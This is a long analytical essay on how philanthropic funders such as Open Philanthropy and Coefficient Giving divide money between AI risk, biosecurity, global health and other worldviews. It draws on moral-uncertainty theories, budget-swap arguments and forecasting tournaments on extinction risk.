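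Greaves and MacAskill give a good example of what worries the sceptics. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably not have thought of promoting science. He might instead have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force, and felt sure that this served the far future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a careful person can include a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and still choose the action that looks best on present information. They are right that ignorance alone does not make expected value useless. But someone still has to estimate the probability and value of the catch-all, and a sceptic has no more reason to trust that guess than the others.

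Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and who gives any credence to a reckless theory, must become reckless. A sceptic who puts a 99% probability on the astronomical calculation being mistaken must therefore still act on it, because the remaining 1% is enough to determine her decision. Her doubts can change that decision only if she refuses to express them as a probability of that sort, so the argument unexpectedly supports her refusal. Karnofsky, who found his own uncertainty hard to model, was in a similar position.

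Such a refusal needs limits, though, or it will excuse ignoring any unwelcome result. Open Philanthropy used rough expected-value estimates to compare hen campaigns with malaria charities, and staff in the longtermist bucket must still judge speculative grants by how far they improve humanity's prospects. A funder who distrusts these calculations when they support giving AI everything, but accepts them when they support giving it half, needs to explain at what point they become unreliable. If the problem is weak evidence, a consistent sceptic might well conclude that AI should get much less than it does now. The objection counts against giving AI nearly everything, but it doesn't support any particular share.

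In an interview quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, Alexander Berger, who now leads Coefficient Giving, described the internal logic of many causes as compelling and "a little bit totalizing", and said he was not ready to commit fully to it. When the interviewer suggested that a rigorous justification for diversifying had proved hard to find, Berger answered, "I just trust philosophy a little bit less."

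*The train to crazy town* offers a more principled version of the same instinct. It argues that going all in on whatever has the highest expected value may be right for ideal agents but is too risky for people who make mistakes. They do better to give each plausible worldview some power of its own. The case for diversification then depends on how reliable the funder's reasoning is. That reliability can improve, and faster in some fields than in others, so a funder who diversifies for this reason has to be willing to let AI's share grow as the evidence for its risks strengthens, or shrink if that evidence weakens.

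## Whether fixed budgets for each worldview are coherent

Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argued that if each worldview gets a fixed sum every year, all of them may achieve less than they could have. This objection applies even if a funder rejects the arithmetic about the far future. Coefficient Giving accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard, but Sempere's objection is harder to accept because it implies that the funder does worse than it could by every standard it cares about.

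### A swap that helps both causes

Suppose a funder gives fixed yearly budgets to AI risk and global health. The table shows how much good the last $10 million does in each cause. The AI units and the health units measure different things, and nobody has to compare them.

| Last $10 million spent on | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 2 units | 6 units |
| Global health | 10 units | 5 units |

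In year one, the funder could move $10 million from AI to health, giving up 2 AI units for 10 health units. If it declines, it apparently values an AI unit at 5 health units or more. If it also declines to move money the other way, it apparently values an AI unit at 5 health units or less, so its exchange rate that year is 5. The same reasoning gives a rate of five-sixths in year two, although the funder has not changed its mind.

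Now suppose it moves $10 million from AI to health in year one and $10 million back in year two. AI work loses 2 units and then gains 6, a net gain of 4. Health gains 10 and then loses 5, a net gain of 5. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

The example assumes that an extra $10 million does as much good as the last $10 million did. With diminishing returns it would do somewhat less, but both causes still gain as long as the extra money buys more than 5 health units in year one and more than 2 AI units in year two. The repayment can also differ from $10 million. AI work gains if it gets back more than $3.3 million, and health gains if it repays less than $20 million. Whenever the exchange rate differs between the two years, some swap of this kind benefits both causes if the sums are small enough.

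The swap also works for a funder who thinks the worldviews are incommensurable. The AI and health staff each need to know only whether their own money will do more good this year or next, but they have to know it in advance. In year one, someone has to predict that AI grants will be three times as good a year later, and Sempere describes estimation in speculative longtermist causes as very rudimentary. He thought better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. He also said he was criticising a simple version of the policy and had little insight into how Open Philanthropy worked internally.

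### Saving and borrowing

A commenter on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* pointed out that a funder with only one worldview would have the same problem. If $10 million of AI money buys 2 units this year and 6 next year, the AI staff can gain 4 units by saving it for a year, without trading with anybody. The health staff can gain 5 by spending $10 million of next year's budget early. Total spending in each year is then the same as under the swap. The problem therefore comes from fixing the amount spent each year, and a funder can correct it while keeping separate budgets.

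The scheme that Open Philanthropy proposed in 2018 already did this in part. Staff could leave money in a bucket if they expected to find better grants later. For straightforward charity, the scheme split the planned 10% into two halves. One half was a fixed 5% of each year's giving, because past generosity could only partly signal good values in the present. The other half was 5% of all available capital, to be spent whenever it would do the most good. Open Philanthropy let GiveWell choose how fast to spend this flexible half, from using it up in five years to making it last more than fifty, and GiveWell chose a speed near the fast end. Together, the two halves led to a $75 million allocation to GiveWell's top charities for 2017.

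Other parts of the 2018 plan made budgets more rigid. Open Philanthropy wanted them to stay fairly stable from year to year and expected to phase in large changes over several years. Its specialists knew their own grants well but not those in other causes, so comparing every grant with every alternative was impractical. Grantees need stability too. Another commenter on Sempere's post said that if funding for animal welfare went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million in successive years, organisations in the field would struggle to get started. Sempere replied that a funder could rebalance every few years, or treat committed money separately from flexible money. Either approach would capture part of the gain from moving money between worldviews. But the worked example overstates what a real funder could achieve, because it assumes that moving money has no downside.

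A funder also should not try to keep the value of the last dollar the same every year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025. In a year like that, the last dollar will probably do less good than before in every cause. The inconsistency Sempere describes appears only when one cause's returns change relative to another's.

Borrowing has a more serious drawback, which the commenter who suggested it pointed out. The staff who work on AI risk might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing more from the farm animal budget, promising to repay the money once they are less alarmed. The animal budget is separate partly to protect animal work in case the AI staff are badly wrong, so the lenders cannot assume that the borrowers are as likely to become less alarmed as more alarmed. The commenter proposed having the AI staff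 predict what evidence would make them more or less alarmed, which would take a good deal of new research. Saving is safer because a bucket that saves risks only its own money. A cautious funder could allow saving freely and limit borrowing. In the example, AI would then get its 4 extra units, while health would get its 5 only if the limit were high enough.

### Deals made before the facts are known

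Open Philanthropy also considered deals between worldviews in 2018. It imagined one agent acting for long-termists and another for near-termists. The agents might agree to give long-termist buckets extra money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within 100 years seems to be above some level X, and to give near-termist buckets extra money if it seems to be below some level Y.

This deal resembles Sempere's swap, with two possible states of the world instead of two years. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be high or low. A long-termist dollar does three times as much good if the risk is high than if it is low, while a near-termist dollar does the same good either way. The near-termists give the long-termists $10 million if the risk is high and receive $20 million from them if it is low. On average, the near-termists gain $5 million and the long-termists lose $5 million. But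 the long-termists get the extra money when it does three times as much good, so they also do more good overall.

Open Philanthropy then combined such deals with the veil of ignorance from Karnofsky's 2016 essay. A funder could honour what Open Philanthropy called a "fairness agreement", the deal that the agents would have made before anyone studied catastrophic risks. If the risks have turned out larger than a person would have expected beforehand, the long-termist share should grow. Karnofsky thought that long-termism would do well under such agreements because, if he was right about transformative AI, the present offered an unusual chance to affect the long-term future, and because few other philanthropists were trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. This argument for spending heavily on AI does not depend on multiplying by a figure as large as 10²⁴.

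It is hard to decide what an uninformed person would have expected. Learning that the chance of collapse is 5% would lead someone who had guessed 1% to send more money to AI, but someone who had guessed 20% to send less. Open Philanthropy gave no values for X and Y, and said it felt "quite unsettled" about how to identify deals of this kind. There is also a conflict of interest, since the people who know most about the risk may work for the bucket that gains from a high estimate.

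It also suggested correcting for what other donors do. If two worldviews seemed equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one, a fair agreement might favour the other. This would justify giving AI a larger share while the field has few funders and a smaller share as more arrive.

Karnofsky's preference for rare chances to do enormous good, which Open Philanthropy called the "outlier opportunities" principle, works like a looser trade between worldviews. Some worldview loses each time the funder applies the principle, but over decades each should eventually benefit. However, the principle covers only extreme cases. Karnofsky's hypothetical grant was about 1,000 times as good as the usual ones, while health money in the worked example is only twice as good in year one as in year two, so a funder following the principle probably wouldn't make that swap.

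Open Philanthropy suggested that the first dollars spent on any worldview might often count as an outlier opportunity, because they pay for staff, the very best grants and advice to other donors. On this reading, every plausible worldview gets a minimum budget however strong the case for AI becomes, but the principle gives no guidance on dividing the rest. It could also justify moving money from malaria nets to an exceptional AI grant. Sempere finds the principle inelegant and would prefer explicit relative values between causes. The principle is vague about what counts as "huge" or "modest", but staff can often tell whether a grant is unusual for their own field, which is much easier than stating its value in another field's terms.

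### What theories of moral uncertainty imply for AI

Philosophers have proposed several general rules for how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. A foundation would give very different shares of its budget to AI risk depending on which rule it followed.

The most popular rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens. Each theory rates its favoured charity as five times better per dollar than the other. Giving everything to soup kitchens then scores 260 in expectation, a 60/40 split scores 308, and giving everything to deworming scores 340. A donor following the rule would therefore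 give all the money to deworming, despite having 40% credence in the other theory.

This calculation needs a common scale for the two theories. If the scale makes the stakes in AI thousands of times larger than those in health, the rule gives AI nearly all the funding. A milder version rescales each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size, which means a theory gets no extra weight for having higher stakes.

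A funder could instead follow only the worldview it finds most credible, but its choice would then depend on how it divides up worldviews. A funder with 40% credence in an AI-focused worldview and 60% in near-termism would follow near-termism. If it split near-termism into two worldviews at 30% each, it would follow the AI-focused one.

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested treating moral theories as delegates to a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) try to make this idea precise in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The result depends heavily on the voting rule. If delegates who favor AI risk funding hold 40% of the seats and a united majority opposes them, they get nothing under simple majority voting unless they can strike a deal. If a lottery weighted by seats picks the winner, they have a 40% chance of controlling the whole budget.

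Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study bargaining between theories as an alternative to voting. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for negotiations between people. For each option, it calculates each theory's gain in choiceworthiness over the outcome if negotiations fail, raises that gain to the power of the funder's credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. It then picks the option with the largest product. Suppose that the funder has 40% credence in the AI worldview and 60% in another, that the good each side achieves is proportional to its money, and that neither side gets anything if negotiations fail. If AI's share is s, the product is s^0.4 × (1 − s)^0.6, which is largest when s is 40%. If the AI side claims that its work matters 1,000 times more, the best split stays the same, because every option's product is multiplied by the same number.

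In Harry Lloyd's property rights theory, each moral theory's representative owns a share of the money equal to the funder's credence in that theory, and may spend it or trade it. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a closely related "moral marketplace". They show why trade matters with the example of a donor torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If each representative spends alone, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and their efforts cancel out. Both representatives think malaria nets are better than nothing, so they agree to spend all the money on nets.

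The next table compares the rules for a funder with 40% credence in an AI-focused worldview and 60% in a global health worldview. In the first column of results, both causes have the diminishing returns Karnofsky guessed at, where ten times the money does twice the good. In the second, only AI has those returns, and each dollar spent on health does as much good as the one before.

| Rule | AI's share, equal diminishing returns | AI's share, constant returns in health |
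|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness, with the whole budget doing 1,000 times as much good in AI | 99.99% | 100% |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness, with both scales stretched to the same range | 36% | 10% |
| Follow the most credible theory | 0% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining, with nothing for either side if talks fail | 40% | 17% |
| Property rights, before any trade | 40% | 40% |

The funder's credences are the same in every row, yet AI's share ranges from none of the money to all of it. Only the rule that allows enormous stakes on a common scale supports giving AI nearly all the money. The table also shows that bargaining may not protect a large AI budget. If returns diminish quickly in AI and not at all in health, a small budget already achieves much of what AI's representative could hope for, so Nash's rule gives most of the money to health, where each extra dollar still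 does as much good as the first.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think Moskovitz and Tuna's giving appears to follow the proportional approach, though they find Open Philanthropy's rationale somewhat imprecise. The resemblance is only partial, because in 2018 Open Philanthropy also wanted to give some extra money to worldviews with more at stake. Neither dividing money in proportion to credence nor Nash bargaining would give a worldview extra money because it has more at stake on a common scale.

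Property rights can also take stakes into account through trade. Lloyd notes that his theory gives each moral theory more influence over the choices that matter most to it. An AI-focused representative who believed the next ten years would be decisive could offer much of their later budget in exchange for more money now. AI's share would then rise well above 40% for a while and fall below it afterwards. The health representative would want a large repayment, since it would be worth little if a catastrophe came first.

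### One year at a time, or several together

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found two main weaknesses in Nash's rule. One is that when the good done is proportional to the money spent, splitting a budget is exactly as good under the rule as tossing a weighted coin for all of it. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

The other, which they call the problem of small worlds, is that the answer can depend on how one groups decisions. In their example, Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Under the rule, she should toss a coin for each choice if she treats them separately. If she treats them together, she should refuse to kill and spend the money on extinction risk,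 because this follows each theory on the choice that matters more according to that theory.

Sempere's objection can be seen as a case of the problem of small worlds. If the AI and health representatives bargain over each year separately, they have nothing to trade and the budgets stay fixed. If they bargain over both years together, they find the swap. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem by saying that a decision should cover all the plans a person is able to decide on now. That excludes a plan for a whole life, which nobody could work out in advance, but includes both of Jenny's choices. A foundation can plan several years ahead, so by this test it should set its budgets over several years.

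Philosophers have not settled whether bargaining is better than maximising expected choiceworthiness. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of that rule, the one that equalises the theories' scales, but in the published version they call the comparison an open question. A funder can therefore prefer separate budgets without making an elementary mistake in decision theory, but cannot claim that decision theory requires them.

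### Whether a bargained rate is arbitrary

Sempere considers trade between worldviews as a fix for fixed budgets, but dislikes it. He calls bargained exchange rates "dangling" because they depend on each side's negotiating position, skill and stubbornness. He thinks a funder would very possibly satisfy its preferences better by working out how much it values each kind of outcome and acting on that.

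In the comments on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, someone illustrated the objection to fixed budgets with a world in which only one koala is left. A funder with a fixed animal budget would spend all of it on the koala, although the same money could do far more for people. Another commenter replied that this could happen only if each bucket of money belonged to a cause rather than a worldview. Open Philanthropy's animal-inclusive bucket belongs to a worldview in which humans matter too, so its staff would spend the money on people once there was so little left to do for animals. This reply works for animals, but less well for AI if the staff of a catastrophic risk bucket can choose only among catastrophic risks.

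The main reply to Sempere is that a common scale is arbitrary too, as Open Philanthropy's example of chickens and humans showed. One commenter argued that looking inward for the right rate assumes that a person has a single coherent set of values, when they may have several and no uniquely best way to combine them. Sempere's side replied that people can estimate their values by reflection, much as they estimate probabilities. That seems reasonable for someone comparing two health programmes, but less convincing for someone unsure whether it is bad that possible people never exist, since reflection may give them a different answer each time.

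The dispute matters less than it seems for the swap itself, because both causes gain in the worked example if health repays anything between $3.3 million and $20 million. Nash's rule, with both sides given equal weight, gives the midpoint of about $11.7 million without comparing AI units with health units. Others might defend $5 million or $15 million, which would divide the gain differently but still leave both causes better off than no swap.

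Coherence does not determine AI's share either. A funder who gives AI 10% of its money and a funder who gives it 90% can both keep a steady exchange rate from year to year, so Sempere's argument does not support critics who think AI gets too much or too little. The argument does somewhat weaken the claim that no exchange rate exists. If a funder made every swap that helped all its worldviews, its spending would look as though it used a fixed exchange rate between AI work and health work. The funder would still need that rate even if it called it a planning tool with no moral meaning.

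### Whether the worldviews have ever traded

There is no public record of a trade between the worldviews. In 2018 Open Philanthropy described such deals as something it might use, but gave no example. Coefficient Giving's current explanation mentions neither trades nor fairness agreements.

Money for global health has not stayed fixed. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving would set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and Coefficient Giving later described a commitment of $1 billion. Coefficient Giving was also expanding its work on AI and biosecurity, so this does not look like one cause giving up money for another. The promise of AI and biosecurity equity to a malaria charity moves money between fields, but the charity owes nothing in return.

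The lack of a recorded trade is weak evidence that none has happened. Without published target shares, an outsider who saw one budget rise and another fall could not tell whether the staff had made a deal or the funders had changed their minds.

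## How worldviews are counted and why AI shares a budget with biosecurity

A funder who divides money between worldviews has to list them first, and the choice of list can change how much AI gets. This is easiest to see with an equal split, which Open Philanthropy never adopted. In 2018 Karnofsky called it "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty" and used it only as a starting point for better methods. The table applies an equal split to several ways of listing the organisation's worldviews, and treats the 2018 long-termist bucket as the forerunner of today's Global Catastrophic Risk worldview.

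| List | Number of equal parts | Share for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The combinations of views Karnofsky considered in 2018 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The buckets he arrived at in 2018 | 3 | 1/3 |
| The main areas of giving in 2024 | 2 | 1/2 |
| The worldviews of 2026 | 4 | 1/4 |
| The worldviews of 2026, with AI and biosecurity counted separately | 5 | 2/5 |

Catastrophic risk gets between a quarter and a half of the money, even though the evidence about AI is the same in every row. Its share drops from a third to a quarter because science now counts as a worldview. The 2024 row uses the areas that Alexander Berger, posting as albrgr (2024), discussed in his yearly report: catastrophic risks, and a health and wellbeing portfolio that included farm animals. A reader complained that he had not shown how much of the health and wellbeing money went to animals.

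### Dividing the credence along with the worldview

Weighting worldviews by credence, as Open Philanthropy preferred, may not stop a set of causes from getting more money when it is counted as two worldviews instead of one. Suppose a funder has 40% credence in a worldview that puts catastrophic risks first, then splits it into two, one about AI and one about biosecurity. If it divides the 40% between them, say into 30% and 10%, they still get 40% of the money together. But if it reassesses each one separately, it may well assign 40% to each. Its credences across all worldviews then add up to 140%, and once it scales them back to 100%, the pair gets 57% of the money.

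In 2018 Open Philanthropy suggested weighting worldviews by the probability that one would endorse each as correct after long reflection. These probabilities add up to 100% only if endorsing one worldview rules out the others, and a person can easily think that AI and engineered pandemics both deserve priority. Coefficient Giving now goes by how "credible or well-supported" it finds each worldview overall. This is closer to rating each worldview separately than to dividing a fixed total among them, so splitting a worldview in two need not lower its rating.

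This is the individuation problem, the lack of an agreed way to decide what counts as one theory and what counts as two. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* raises it against the rule of following only the most credible theory, because splitting a theory in two can also change what that rule recommends.

Minimum budgets have the same weakness. A funder might guarantee every worldview a minimum because the first dollars do the most good. If it counts AI and biosecurity as separate worldviews, catastrophic risk gets two minimums, whatever the funder's credences are.

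### Worldviews and ordinary disagreements

Karnofsky's 2016 definition doesn't settle when two views count as different worldviews, because almost any disagreement about giving involves facts, morality or method. Yet few people would say that two malaria donors hold different worldviews because one thinks nets save more lives per dollar and the other thinks vaccines do. They have the same goal and would accept the same kind of evidence, so they can put a probability on each answer and act on the weighted average.

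Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2018 suggests a stricter test, under which two views can share a bucket if both sides would accept the same measure of success. It separated the animal-inclusive view from the human-centric one because it could find no neutral unit for comparing chickens with people. It separated long-termists from near-termists partly because near-termists distrust the calculation that would decide between the two views.

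Karnofsky used this test to reduce four worldviews to three. He took animal-inclusive and human-centric long-termism equally seriously, but thought the odds that civilisation eventually reaches a "highly enlightened, empowered, and robust state" were a good measure for both. Presumably a wiser civilisation would also treat animals better. He suspected that the two could count as a single hybrid worldview for practical purposes.

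Some long-termists who care about animals are uneasy about this. In *Is eventually expanding beyond our solar system necessary*, a discussion of Cotra's 2021 interview, one of them objected to her apparent assumption that long-termists care only about humans. The commenter argued that how far ahead to look and which beings to count are separate questions, and that counting animals changes long-term priorities at least somewhat, for instance by giving more weight to preventing a permanent dystopia. A future in which people flourish and factory farms spread to other planets might look like a success to a long-termist who counts only humans and a disaster to one who also counts animals.

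Still, the commenter tentatively thought that animal-inclusive long-termists should keep prioritizing existential risk, with extinction as a main focus, and later reported that Cotra basically agreed. Merging the two views therefore seems a reasonable approximation for most AI grants, since both kinds of long-termist want to prevent an AI takeover. It would work less well for a grant about how future AI systems treat animals.

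Open Philanthropy could have divided worldviews further. Karnofsky noted that two people might agree about cows but disagree about chickens, and he considered separating people who follow one chain of reasoning to its end from people who weigh many rough arguments together. He left these divisions out because he thought the disagreements over animals and the long term caused the most serious problems for a common metric. That is a sensible practical judgement, but it makes the number of worldviews depend partly on which disagreements the funder finds troublesome.

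### Whether AI and biosecurity pass as one worldview

AI and biosecurity belong in the same bucket because they can be judged by a shared measure. Open Philanthropy put both in its long-termist bucket in 2018 because it expected work on both to improve civilisation's long-run prospects, and it was willing in both cases to act on speculative reasoning. People who prefer biosecurity grants to AI grants usually differ from those who prefer AI grants over which danger is greater, what anyone can do about it, or how much money the field can use. The funder can handle these factual disagreements with probabilities inside one bucket.

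However, the evidence for AI risk differs in kind from the evidence for pandemic risk. Pandemics have happened many times, and engineers can measure how well a respirator works, but nobody has observed an AI takeover. Greaves and MacAskill could use published cost estimates for pandemic preparation but had no hard quantitative evidence for AI. A cautious donor might therefore accept forecasts of engineered pandemics but reject forecasts of AI takeover as guesswork, much the same complaint near-termists make about long-termism.

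Coefficient Giving's current list makes that complaint harder to dismiss. It distinguishes worldviews by theory of change, kind of evidence and timescale, as well as by moral priorities. A supporter of scientific research and a supporter of malaria nets may have identical values and differ mainly about how progress happens. If that difference is enough to make two worldviews, there is a similar case for separating AI and biosecurity. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's annual letter of March 2026 that the organisation has no single theory of change for making AI go well, while its biosecurity team follows a four-part plan: protective equipment, buildings that resist the spread of germs, systems that detect any new pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures.

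If only differences in values separate worldviews, AI and biosecurity stay together, but science probably has to rejoin global health. That would leave three worldviews and raise catastrophic risk's equal share from a quarter back to a third. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its four worldviews are not exhaustive and gives no rule for adding or removing one.

### A worldview about unlikely events

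The long-termist bucket of 2018 aimed to improve the odds of a good long-run future, and could fund work on peace between major powers or on how governments make decisions. Coefficient Giving now defines its successor, the Global Catastrophic Risk worldview, by the type of event it aims to prevent, "low-probability but high-impact events". That definition fits someone who worries about pandemics only for the sake of people alive today as well as it fits a long-termist.

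People who think an AI catastrophe is likely do not fit a worldview defined by low-probability risks. Even Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance over the next hundred years, the highest he gave for any single risk, is strange to call low when the outcome is the loss of humanity's future.

Coefficient Giving's definition uses "low-probability" to describe the events themselves. It would be easier to defend if the term described a grant's chance of success. When Karnofsky described AI risk as a long shot in 2016, he meant that grants to reduce it would probably achieve nothing. This could be true however likely the catastrophe is, because one funder may have little influence over it. The probability that powerful AI will arrive is a separate matter. In his 2026 letter, Berger calls continued fast progress "the default path rather than an aberration", but he can believe this and still think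 a catastrophe unlikely. A worldview built around funding long shots would cover AI however likely powerful AI or a catastrophe is.

The wording affects what kind of disagreement the funder thinks it has. If an AI staff member puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and a malaria donor puts it at one in a million, they disagree about a fact, but they may share all their values and agree on how to treat tiny probabilities. A higher estimate of AI risk strengthens the case for spending money on it but weakens the case for assigning it to a special worldview.

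### How the shared money is divided

Coefficient Giving publishes no formula for dividing money between AI and biosecurity. Berger's letter describes the usual aim as equalising marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that another dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. Berger also mentions zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews and between funds. Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, oversees both AI and biosecurity, with George Rosenfeld as deputy. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new long-termist commitments, including those in both fields, to reconsider its standard for funding.

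Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the amounts in the next table. The AI figures cover technical safety research, security and building up the field.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far | About 13% |

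The 2026 row compares a forecast for the whole year with spending for part of it, so biosecurity's final share may well be higher. One AI grant that year, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was about as large as all the funding biosecurity had received so far.

Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that ten times the money does twice the good. AI got 5.4 times as much as biosecurity in 2025, which by this rule is the best split if a given sum does a little over three times as much good in AI as in biosecurity. Ord's estimates put the risk from AI at three times that from engineered pandemics, though the match may be a coincidence. Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which make a dollar of AI work 5,000 times as effective, would leave biosecurity with almost nothing.

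The nearly constant ratio in 2024 and 2025 could mean that the staff compared the two fields and found that both deserved to double, or that they raised both budgets without comparing them closely. Biosecurity funding doesn't seem to have a fixed ceiling. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* (2026), its team expected to direct more than $100 million that year, and it has since directed about $150 million.

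### What people in biosecurity say

Some of the funder's own staff think biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety at the margin. Abbey wrote this in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* on behalf of the Coefficient Giving team that pays for training and career programmes. Abbey could name only one programme devoted entirely to biosecurity, and encouraged organisations to start more, especially in cities with many biologists and engineers. People who run such programmes replied enthusiastically, and one commenter agreed that the work had been "extremely neglected for a long time".

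If Abbey is right, another dollar would do more good in biosecurity than in AI, so the shared budget has not equalised returns. But the complaint is mainly about a shortage of programmes and trained people, which a larger budget would fix only slowly. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work in both fields. Neither Abbey nor the people who replied asked for biosecurity to become a separate worldview.

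*Why we’re launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* also calls biological defence tractable and severely neglected, but it draws heavily on the thinking of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, so it adds little independent support.

How neglected biosecurity looks depends on how broadly it is defined. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a rough estimate done under contract for Open Philanthropy in at most 40 hours, puts yearly biosecurity spending at about $130 billion, including up to $100 billion from governments and about $1 billion from philanthropy. Funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, provide roughly 4% of the philanthropic money. The paper also includes a guess that they provide over 80% of the philanthropic money aimed specifically at global catastrophes. The field as a whole has many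 funders, but work on engineered pandemics appears to have very few besides Coefficient Giving.

### One budget or two

The best argument for a shared budget is that it allows AI and biosecurity grants to be compared directly. In her 2021 interview, Cotra described an attempt to estimate what the long-termists' last dollar would buy. The estimate was based on research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and came to about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. She considered this figure conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective. She could use a biosecurity project as a benchmark for AI grants only because both aimed to reduce existential risk.

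The two fields also overlap. Coefficient Giving's spring call for biosecurity proposals (2026) warned that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop new biological weapons, and Abbey counts a rogue AI among the possible attackers. The biosecurity estimate reports that most spending on AI misuse seemed to be counted as AI safety already. If the budgets were separate, someone would have to decide which one should fund a test of whether a chatbot can help design a virus, and each team might leave it to the other.

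Some biosecurity work is also preparation for powerful AI. Cotra argued in a later interview with 80,000 Hours that people should now concentrate on work that takes a long time to set up and that future AI systems will be least able to speed up. Her example was a colleague's work on biodefence infrastructure. Factories for protective equipment take time to build even if an AI can design the equipment quickly.

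The case for giving AI and biosecurity separate budgets rests on the possibility that the AI staff are wrong. Worldview diversification protects funding for malaria nets and hen welfare from a mistaken alarm about AI, but it doesn't protect funding for biosecurity. Under Karnofsky's rule, if Oehlsen and her colleagues came to believe that money does ten times as much good in AI as in biosecurity, biosecurity's best share would drop from about 15% to just under 4%. They would be making that judgement under great pressure to respond to AI. If they were wrong, biosecurity specialists could not easily rebuild their field after several years of low funding.

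Coefficient Giving could give biosecurity this protection without making it a worldview, by guaranteeing it a minimum inside the catastrophic-risk budget, with the money coming from AI work. It already lets donors support its funds individually, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy was willing to create buckets as narrow as one for reducing pandemic risk. If biosecurity instead became a fifth worldview under an equal split, its share of all the money would rise from 4% to 20% at the 2025 ratio, while AI's would fall from 21% to 20%. Nearly all of biosecurity's increase would come from global health, science and animals, each of which would lose a fifth of its budget.

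## Sceptical estimates and whether AI risk deserves even a limited share

A guaranteed minimum would protect biosecurity funding from an AI team that is too alarmed, but it would not show whether the alarm is justified. Separate budgets can make that harder to find out, because staff do not hold AI grants to the same standard as malaria grants. A sceptic can therefore object that a separate budget lets AI grants be funded on weak estimates without competing against causes with better evidence.

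Estimates of health charities' benefits are discounted more heavily than estimates of existential risk. GiveWell divides its estimate of the benefit of deworming by about eight because the case for it relies heavily on one randomised trial. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) looked for a similar discount in estimates of existential risk, for which there are no trials, and could not find one.

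In the comments, Ben West replied that worldview diversification already partly corrects for this, because a fixed share limits how much money an inflated estimate can direct to AI risk, whatever number the AI staff believe. West doubted that it corrects by the right amount. It is also blunt, since it restrains strong and weak AI grants alike. And it works only if the funder has not already enlarged the share because of the same estimates. Open Philanthropy may well have done that, since it wanted the shares to reflect how much is at stake.

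### What forecasters expect

The largest forecasting tournament on these questions took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely various disasters were. Of these, 89 were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They forecast and debated in four stages, and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting each other's answers. The table combines results from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* with the range of AI forecasts. The expert column covers all the experts in the first row and only AI experts in the others.

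| Chance of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause, median | 1% | 6% |
| AI, a quarter of forecasters at or below | Close to 0 | 0.25% |
| AI, median | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI, a quarter of forecasters at or above | 1% | 12% |

The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. Among those who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates, so the gap between the two groups remained.

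The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the gap again barely moved, and that answering one of the best short-term questions for settling the dispute would be expected to narrow it by only about one point. But much of the disagreement is about this century, because when asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm and the worried group gave 40%.

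Both medians may reflect who chose to take part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Some low estimates, however, may come from people who have not heard the arguments. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried.

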